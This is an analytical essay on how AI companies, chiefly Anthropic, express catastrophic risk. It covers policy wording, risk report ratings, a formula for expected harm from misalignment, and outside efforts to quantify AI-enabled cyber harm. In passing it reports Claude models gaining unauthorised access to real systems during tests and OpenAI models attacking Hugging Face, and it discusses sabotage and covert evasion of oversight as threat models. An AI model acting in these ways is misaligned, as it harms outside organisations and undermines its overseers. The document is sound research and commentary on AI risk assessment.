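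Taken literally, this wording requires the company to estimate how much more likely an attack becomes and how many people it would hurt before deciding whether a model has reached the level. But the wording specifies no unit of measurement, and evaluators can test a model's answers about weapons far more easily than they can estimate deaths from attacks that haven't happened. In practice, the company may test whether the model has the capability and assume the harm.

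### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. The report covers several *threat models*, specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe. For each threat model, Anthropic promises to "analyze remaining absolute risk", meaning the risk left after its safeguards. It also promises an "overall risk assessment" and an explanation of whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

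In Anthropic's policy, "absolute risk" means the total risk, as opposed to *marginal* risk, which is the risk that one company's models add. A company argues from marginal risk when it claims that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models already pose it. Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is small. In medicine, absolute risk is usually a number, such as a 2% chance of a heart attack, but Anthropic could meet this commitment entirely in words.

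The policy does give exact figures on other subjects. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A footnote explains that if computing power and efficiency together normally produce a 9-fold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold one, because two normal years of progress multiply to 9 × 9. The policy also requires that at least 200 employees receive the full, unredacted risk report.

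There is no comparable figure for the probability of a catastrophe or the harm it would do. As with the US launch rule, the drafters included numbers where they wanted them, so "analyze" and "assessment" are hard to read as commitments to give a number.

A numerical threshold has made one of Anthropic's judgements easier to check. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's August risk report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. If the threshold had been "substantial" acceleration, METR would have had much less to test, as outsiders do when they want to check whether a catastrophic risk is "low".

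### Severity in Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic recently lowered the severity threshold for one of its risk categories. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April, had a category for new chemical and biological weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as Covid-19. A revision in May extended the category to weapons that could cause events "comparable to or worse than" Covid-19, so it now covers an attack about as bad as the pandemic.

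The company changed the required capability at the same time. In April, a model qualified if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it must be able to replace scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Neither version requires an estimate of how many people a weapon would kill, and the comparison with Covid-19 doesn't specify whether to count deaths, illness or economic damage.

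The category for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions is even harder to express as a death toll, because it covers sabotage that would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model might secretly alter how Anthropic trains its successor. The policy doesn't require any of the three numbers an assessor would need to estimate the expected loss: the probability of the sabotage, the amount by which it raises the odds of a catastrophe, and the harm the catastrophe would do.

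### The promise to "quantify risk"

Anthropic has described its reports in stronger terms than its policy uses. The 24 February 2026 entry in the policy's online changelog introduces risk reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Neither version 3.1 nor version 3.4 requires this.

Version 3.4 made five changes. It revised the threshold for automated research, limited who must receive the unredacted report, and let a report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It also required the company to disclose when it has redacted something, and allowed several outside reviewers to divide the review of a report. None of these changes affects how the company must express risk, and its promises about absolute risk and an overall assessment have not changed since April.

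Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk hasn't changed either. The company uses the term in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. Its threshold has no number but seems to be far higher than California's. An attack that killed 60 people could meet California's threshold, but it wouldn't destabilise the world.

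In its policy, Anthropic promises an analysis of the remaining risk from each threat, an overall assessment, and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. Readers can fairly hold the company to those promises, but the lack of a death toll in a report would not alone be fair grounds for accusing it of breaking the policy. The sentence on the web page is a one-line summary in a list of updates.

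It is still a public description of the reports, so readers can fairly ask whether it is accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives conclusions such as "low" and "very unlikely" in its headings. A report that contained only such words would not quantify risk in any ordinary sense. One that gave a probability but no estimate of harm would quantify risk if "risk" means probability, but only one of its two components under the ISO/IEC definition. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating which definition it uses or by changing the description.

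Anthropic's promise to weigh risks against benefits is a better basis for asking about severity. Its definition of catastrophic risk could include both a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and the same chance of killing everyone, but these would need very different benefits to justify them. The company therefore can't explain its decision properly without describing how much harm it had in mind. It could give a range rather than a precise figure, or argue that the decision would be the same at any plausible level of harm.

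Outside reviewers could demand that a risk report quantify the consequences of a catastrophe. They must consider whether the report contains "sufficient information to assess the identified risks", and they publish their findings. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

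Zinner reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The duty to arrange a review depends on a *model* crossing the threshold, so it isn't clear that the announcement triggered it.

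Enforcing any of these promises would be difficult. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, but Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the critic Nathan Calvin considers that document weaker than the main policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. If Anthropic failed to deliver the promised risk analysis, it might therefore break its own policy without breaking California law. But the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance framework, so it could also apply to statements in the company's risk reports or on its website.

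## What do published AI risk reports say about probability and consequences?

Anthropic's risk reports mostly rate the danger from the company's models as "low" or "very low". Their main conclusions contain no number for either probability or harm, so they aren't probability-only assessments in the strict sense. In the 2012 spent-fuel case, by contrast, the NRC analysed in detail how likely a pool fire was but left out the consequences.

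### Three reports and one checklist

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models that Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025 might, acting on their own and against their developers' intentions, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full text of the pilot, Anthropic (2025) described how reassured it was about each of several pathways to a catastrophe. It was strongly reassured about pathways that required a model to work reliably for a long time without detection, and less so about those that required only a single action.

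Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, on 10 February 2026. Its first full risk report, later that month, used much of the same argument and added three other dangers: automated research, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and new kinds of these weapons. The second full report followed on 14 August 2026.

The table applies one checklist to the main conclusions of the pilot and the two full reports.

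| | Pilot, October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name scenarios? | Yes, several pathways to sabotage | Yes, four threats, with eight pathways for sabotage | Yes, three threats, with eight pathways for misalignment |
| How does it express probability? | In words | In words | In words |
| How does it express consequences? | As a category, "catastrophic outcomes" | In words, with one relative figure | In words, as "expected harm" |
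| What about the largest losses? | Inside the category, with no sizes | The same | The same |
| Does it state uncertainty? | Yes, by pathway | Yes, most of all for new weapons | Yes, and it affects a rating |
| Who reviewed it from outside? | METR | METR, on automated research | METR, on misalignment |

The reports cover scenarios and uncertainty well, and they clearly reflect thought about consequences. But "the risk is low" combines probability and harm in one rating, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic quantifies neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its consequences.

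### What "very low" leaves open

In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage and known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people. If its probability is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 100 deaths. At 1 in 10,000, it is 100,000 deaths. Many people would call both probabilities very low, but the benefits needed to justify the two risks differ by a factor of 1,000.

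The summary table of ratings doesn't specify a period either, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means per year or for as long as people use the model. Anthropic also committed to assessing both marginal and absolute risk for each threat, with "absolute" meaning the risk across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. These could differ greatly, but the table has only one phrase for each threat.

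The longer discussion of sabotage is better organised, with separate headings for the "likelihood of impact" and the "potential magnitude of impact", which correspond to the second and third parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. Under likelihood, Anthropic described two illustrative cases. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight, depending also on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. Readers can at least use these cases to judge whether the probability is rising or falling.

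In discussing magnitude, Anthropic calculates the expected harm of sabotage from how much it raises the probability of some later catastrophe, since sabotage would do its damage mainly that way. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *p* × *H*. If sabotage raises the probability by half, to 1.5*p*, it adds 0.5 × *p* × *H*, which is half the catastrophe's original expected harm, whatever *p* and *H* are.

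This relative figure helps a company decide which dangers to work on first. It doesn't help anyone weigh those dangers against the benefits of AI, because the impact of the other threats is still unknown. But it does clarify the report's wording. The main text describes the potential impact of sabotage as "nearly as big" as that of the other threats, and the attached footnote implies that it is about half as big, which few readers would have guessed from "nearly". Anthropic gave 50% as a minimum, so the impact could be closer to that of the other threats.

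### The formula in the August report

Anthropic rebuilt its argument about *misalignment* for the August report. Anthropic uses the term for a model working in ways that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflict with the company's published principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

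Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its precautions fail to prevent. This is an expected loss, so it includes severity as well as probability.

Anthropic then divides the total into three parts:

- harm from misalignment that arises by itself in training and acts through one of the eight listed pathways;
- harm from misalignment that arises by itself but acts in some way not on the list;
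- harm from misalignment that a person or another AI model introduced deliberately.

It divides the harm through the listed pathways again, by the kind of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is the sort that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

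expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but useful only if someone can estimate their terms. Anthropic rates most of the terms in eight numbered claims, as the table shows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Will Anthropic prevent the harm? |
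|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since it has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with probability, as low | Likely |

The eight claims include no rating of how much harm unknown, pervasive misalignment would do. This is probably the worst case in the table, because a capable model would be working against its developers in most situations without their knowledge. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, and "somewhat likely" means that Anthropic would prevent 60% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 times the missing figure. That is 4,000 expected deaths if the missing figure is a million deaths, and 4 million if it is a billion.

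Anthropic could omit an estimate of the harm if the probability were so small that no plausible amount of harm would matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost in court with that argument in 2012 because it hadn't examined the consequences. The ruling doesn't bind an AI company, but its reasoning still applies. "Very unlikely" is also a much weaker claim than the NRC's.

### Why the terms depend on each other

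Another difficulty with the formula is that several of its ratings rest on the same assumption, Claim 1. This is the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too. The two generators in the nuclear example had a similar weakness, because one batch of bad fuel could disable both.

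An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities.

| | Chance of pervasive misalignment | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No strong covert capabilities (90%) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Strong covert capabilities (10%) | 5% | 90% |
| Average of each column | 0.59% | 18% |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.11% of the full harm. The correct method, multiplying along each row first and then averaging, gives about 0.46%. This is more than four times as much because misalignment is most likely in the case where prevention mostly fails.

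The formula can account for this if its last term is the share of harm that gets through *when misalignment exists*, which is 78% in the example, not 18%. thezvi makes the same objection in words, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and is unlikely to have prevented the harm. Anthropic partly allows for this by rating prevention as only "somewhat likely" in that case and "likely" in the others. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether the allowance is large enough.

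Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is good enough for the risk of harm outside them to be low. Kaplan and Garrick added a row called "other", whereas Anthropic relies on its judgement that it has thought of the important cases. thezvi finds this unconvincing because Anthropic designed its precautions with those eight pathways in mind, so having dealt with them is weak evidence that it would cope with something it hadn't expected.

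He also objects to excluding honest mistakes. In his view, the failures at OpenAI that led up to its models' attack on the company Hugging Face did mostly incidental harm, which no person or model intended. Leaving such harm out of the definition lowers the rated risk without making anyone safer, unless another part of the assessment covers it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low" from October 2025 until the summer of 2026, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". As in a risk matrix, a risk can grow a good deal within one band before its label changes.

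In June, the executive summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 called the alignment risk "low", while a later section called it "very low". (A *system card* is the document an AI company publishes about a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.) Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Before then, a reader who noticed the discrepancy would have had no underlying figure to settle it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's mistake about pandemic deaths was much easier to find because they had published their inputs.

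Seven weeks later, in the August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", this time deliberately. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain.

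Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

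Believing that the arguments support "very low" and still choosing "low" makes sense if "very low" is the risk *given that the arguments are sound*. Ord and colleagues treated the safety case for particle colliders this way. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they aren't. With 99% confidence in the arguments, the overall chance is about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,700, although no step in the arguments has changed.

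On this reading, the incidents were evidence about the arguments. Claim 5 depends on Anthropic noticing harmful behaviour in time to stop it but, as thezvi explains, the company found its own incidents only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through old records.

thezvi also doubts that "very low" was ever available. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words belong to a single scale, the total must be at least "low" too. Anthropic could answer that its overall rating leaves deliberate misalignment out, but that would make the rating narrower than the definition of risk it starts from. He himself would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Since nobody has strictly defined the three levels, it isn't clear whether he and Anthropic disagree by a factor of two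 or a factor of a thousand.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section for omissions and misstatements, with access to internal documents and discussions. The review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also called one part of the section "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism Anthropic accepted as fair. The review isn't independent evidence, since the reviewer was one of the models under assessment, but it does show a disagreement that readers couldn't see from the "low" rating alone.

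### A rating that changed after the fact

Anthropic also raised a rating it had already published. In February it called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low, but it now thinks the risk at that time was low.

The reason was that the February report, as Anthropic now writes, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". On these platforms, outside contractors paid by Anthropic converse with its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological content weren't working there. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models.

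Anthropic used another model to search the contractors' messages for dangerous content, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of those from the safety exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered.

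This is how an assessor should react to a surprise, and The Next Web points out that few companies publish corrections to their own safety reports. The episode also shows that a rating covers only the scenarios its assessors considered. In February, Anthropic qualified its rating with "not negligible", which could have covered a mistake of this kind, but readers can't check whether it did because the phrase doesn't specify how large the risk is.

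### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed parts of all three reports. Its reviews mostly test whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The reviewers, who had also seen nonpublic material from Anthropic, didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. The risk may well have been very low anyway. But if Anthropic had claimed that the chance was below 1 in 10,000, a reviewer could also have said what probability the evidence did support.

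Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

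The reviewers and the company agree on a word. Their agreement has some value because the reviewers had read passages that the public can't see, but it is weaker than METR's check on the pace of AI progress, which had a numerical threshold to test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested an external review of the August report when it came out.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. One of the most common omissions was a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

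These scores measure what companies promise, so they don't show how well anyone assessed a particular model. But the missing limit helps explain why the reports contain so few numbers. The NRC's staff calculate a core-damage frequency partly because they have a benchmark to compare it with, and a company without one has much less use for a figure.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report what their models can do, and say less about how much risk those capabilities create. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It then described the safeguards it had added. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached none of the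 company's critical capability levels.

Both documents contain many numbers, but most are test results, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. To calculate a risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do.

This format began with Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each, to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Such frameworks don't require a company to describe the remaining risk, though Anthropic now tries to do so.

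Outsiders can criticise the missing term in Anthropic's formula only because the company published the formula. It would therefore be unfair to treat its reports as the worst of the group because their ratings are vague. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, now thinks they are valuable because they disclose alarming facts the company could have withheld.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which he argued that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lies deeper than specific rules. If he is right, requiring reports to include a probability and a death toll wouldn't fix much by itself, because a careless company could produce poor estimates of both.

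### Why the companies use words

The companies' best defence for not giving numbers is that the science is too new to support them. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the August report, it described the probabilities for that threat as "difficult to assess" and said it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on generators and valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI models working against their developers. A probability of 1 in 5,000 would therefore come largely from the hunches of a few employees.

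The companies can argue that considering only catastrophes already settles the question of severity, because everyone knows the loss would be immense. Only its likelihood would then be left to discuss, as with the two heat shields for the same spacecraft.

However, catastrophes vary in size, unlike the loss of one spacecraft. The February report covered both a small group with a known chemical weapon, which might kill thousands of people, and a new disease "far beyond" Covid-19, which might kill billions. Even among disasters that kill at least 10 million people, the largest possible one would kill about 800 times as many as the smallest. Harm is also a quantity to assess in Anthropic's formula, and assessing it would be pointless if severity were fixed.

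The argument that the science is immature is stronger, but it is a better reason to give wide ranges than to use adjectives. Anthropic has already published such a range. Its August report discusses how fast AI might improve once it automates its own development, and mentions an effective increase in scale of "something like" 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, so it is clearly not a measurement, but readers can still see what sort of change the company has in mind.

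An equally wide range for deaths would run from 1,000 to 10 billion, which is more than the world's population. Anthropic would need a narrower range for it to be worth publishing. It already seems to have something useful to publish about the probability, though. If its senior staff disagree about the likelihood, it could ask each of them for an estimate and report the lowest, median and highest. Estimates between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 would mean that their disagreement over "low" and "very low" was mostly about wording. If the estimates ran from 1 in 50 to 1 in a million, readers would know that the company had not yet settled how dangerous its models are.

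## Can the harm from an AI catastrophe be estimated in numbers?

Several groups outside the AI companies have tried to quantify harm that the companies describe in words. The most detailed attempt concerns cybercrime and comes mainly from SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated the companies' safety frameworks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object that company frameworks limit models' capabilities but don't measure the risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

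### From test scores to dollars

The method treats the expected annual damage from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 70 |
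| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | about $265 million |

The expected damage rises to more than 2.5 times its old level, even though no factor rises by more than 40%. An assessor who looked only at the chance of success would report a change from 5% to 7%.

The researchers get real figures in six steps. They first choose nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, out of the 560 possible combinations of their types of attacker, target and attack. They then divide each scenario into the four factors, and divide the attacker's chance of success further into stages that must all succeed.

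In the third step, Murray and colleagues estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help, using police records, incident reports and data from security companies. A specialist reviewed each of these baseline estimates. To test this kind of review, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to the factors. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. The fifth step is to ask specialists how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. When a company releases a new model, anyone can use its test score to look up the estimated risk without assembling the specialists again. But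 once an AI can solve every task in the tests, further progress doesn't raise its score, so the estimated risk stays the same however much the real risk grows.

The last step combines the specialists' answers by simulation. A computer picks one specialist at random, draws a value for each factor from that specialist's range, and calculates an annual loss from those values. It repeats this many times. The researchers can then say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

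That sentence is about *expected* damage. The simulation shows how unsure the specialists are about the average annual damage, not how much worse than average a bad year could be. It would give the same result for many small attacks and one rare, enormous attack if their expected losses were equal, as they were for the ferry and the dam. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

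Their choice of curve adds to the problem. For a quantity with no natural maximum, such as damage, they fit a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the three values are $100,000, $400,000 and $2 million, the average is about $620,000. This curve gives zero probability to damage above $2 million. If one successful attack in a thousand caused $1 billion of damage, those attacks alone would add $1 million to the average, more than the whole estimate.

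### Nine specialists and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues assembled a panel of people for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand payment. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

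Each specialist judged ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Because one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, the researchers also tried asking the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds.

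| | Nine people | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each stage | Moderate disagreement | Within 6% of the people on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | Much wider disagreement, which grew with the AI's ability | Up to 70% lower than the people |
| Increase in total risk from AI | In places more than ten times the simulated experts' figure | Smaller, with less spread |

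The two panels nearly agreed about probabilities but differed widely on quantities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attacks has no such limit. Still, an assessment that reports only a probability may leave out the part experts are least sure about.

Moderate differences in the factors can explain a large difference in the total. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% as large.

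The people's results were also so lopsided that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the average. A single pessimist can have this effect. If eight specialists expected $100 million of damage a year and a ninth expected $10 billion, the average would be $1.2 billion, twelve times what the other eight expected. Publishing only that average would be a mistake, but so would discarding the ninth estimate, since that specialist may know something the others don't.

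It isn't clear whether to trust the panel of specialists or the panel of simulated experts. Specialists whose views are far from the group's might be expected to give wider ranges, and some did. On a scale where 1 means that a specialist's ranges widened perfectly in step with their distance from the group, scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One specialist's figure for AI-assisted crime was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the specialist overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes made the mistake of predicting less risk from a more capable AI. It is also awkward to ask an AI model how dangerous AI models are, although no one has shown that this biases the answers.

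Simulated experts produced the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues think the totals may be systematically too low and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They found that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase overall. In some scenarios AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed, while in others it increased the number of attempts or the damage each one caused. An assessment that tracked only success rates would miss some of the increase in expected damage.

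### Bands of severity

Losses from cybercrime can be estimated in numbers because it happens every day and victims can count what they lose. For dangers without such a record, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) estimate harm only in orders of magnitude in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They build on nuclear engineers' methods but give up precision to cover more dangers, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

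An assessor using the workbook goes through a list of an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge and connections to the outside world. For each item, the assessor imagines step by step how it could lead to harm, then places that harm in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The table gives the lower limits of the severity bands as printed.

| Band | Deaths | Damage | An example they give |
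|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

These bands are much more informative than the word "catastrophic". They also widen as they go up. The second band starts at 20 times as many deaths as the first, and the sixth at about 143 times as many as the fifth. Wisakanto and colleagues generated the limits from a mathematical sequence because they reasoned that harm from AI can cascade through society, but nobody measured how such harm is distributed.

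In four of the six rows, the limits imply that one death is equivalent to $10 million of damage. The "devastating" row implies $1 million, which looks like a missing zero. This could change a rating, because a $50 billion loss counts as "devastating" under the printed limit but only as "severe" under the one probably intended. A column for lost jobs seems to contain a similar error. Its "devastating" band starts at 12 million people out of work for a year, while the worse "extreme" band starts at 15,000.

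The top band equates 500 million deaths with $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death. This may be deliberate, since at $10 million per death the limit would be $5,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. Converting deaths to dollars therefore stops working for the worst disasters.

The workbook then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Rare disasters can score highly, which avoids one of the faults Cox found in risk matrices. For example, a 1 in 500,000 chance of more than 500 million deaths gets a 7. But the levels can still rank risks wrongly. A 1 in 5 chance of 45,000 deaths, an expected loss of 9,000, gets an 8, while a near-certain accident that kills 30,000 people gets a 7.

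The likelihood scale also has a gap between 1 in a trillion, where its lowest band ends, and 1 in 100 million, where the next begins. A 1 in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 8 deaths, does not fit in the table. One of the bounds in the collider dispute, 1 in 50 billion, would fall into the same gap.

An assessor can enter the same scenario at several severities, each with its own likelihood. This is probably the scheme's best feature for estimating harm, because the entries together form a rough exceedance curve.

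Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gave a similar task to a much larger group, asking 272 experts in a Delphi study to divide probability among five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The task required experts to consider both how likely harm is and how bad it could be.

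The problem is that the highest category of harm is so wide. A catastrophe in this study could kill anywhere from a million to 8 billion people, a range of 8,000 to 1, whereas the top band in the workbook has a range of only 16 to 1. If an expert gives a risk a 5% chance of causing more than a million deaths, the expected loss is at least 50,000 deaths but could be as high as 400 million.

Even the lower figure depends on the harm being deaths. The two examples in the definition treat a million deaths as comparable to $100 billion, or $100,000 a life, which is a hundredth of the rate in most of the workbook's rows. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be in the same category as a major pandemic. An expert's probability of a "catastrophic" outcome therefore covers either kind of harm, and nobody can convert it into a number of deaths without knowing how the expert divided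 it between the two. Asking about deaths and money separately would solve this, and adding a second, higher threshold would narrow the range.

### Invented disasters and real insurers

Somebody has to think of the disaster before any of these methods can be used. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle. It proposes that one team regularly write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and that a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each.

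The idea comes from a US government programme on terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One recent exercise described a bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day, the wind and the area affected. An insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings there and how many people work in them. It can then estimate its losses with a long but manageable calculation, which it couldn't do if asked about terrorism in general.

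Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that God alone knows. Each new story moves an event from the last group into the second. After several rounds, the estimate of annual loss is

λ₁ × ξ₁ + λ₂ × ξ₂ + …

where λ (lambda) is how often a catastrophe of one type happens and ξ (xi, here with a different meaning from its use in extreme value theory) is its average cost. The sum includes both observed and imagined types.

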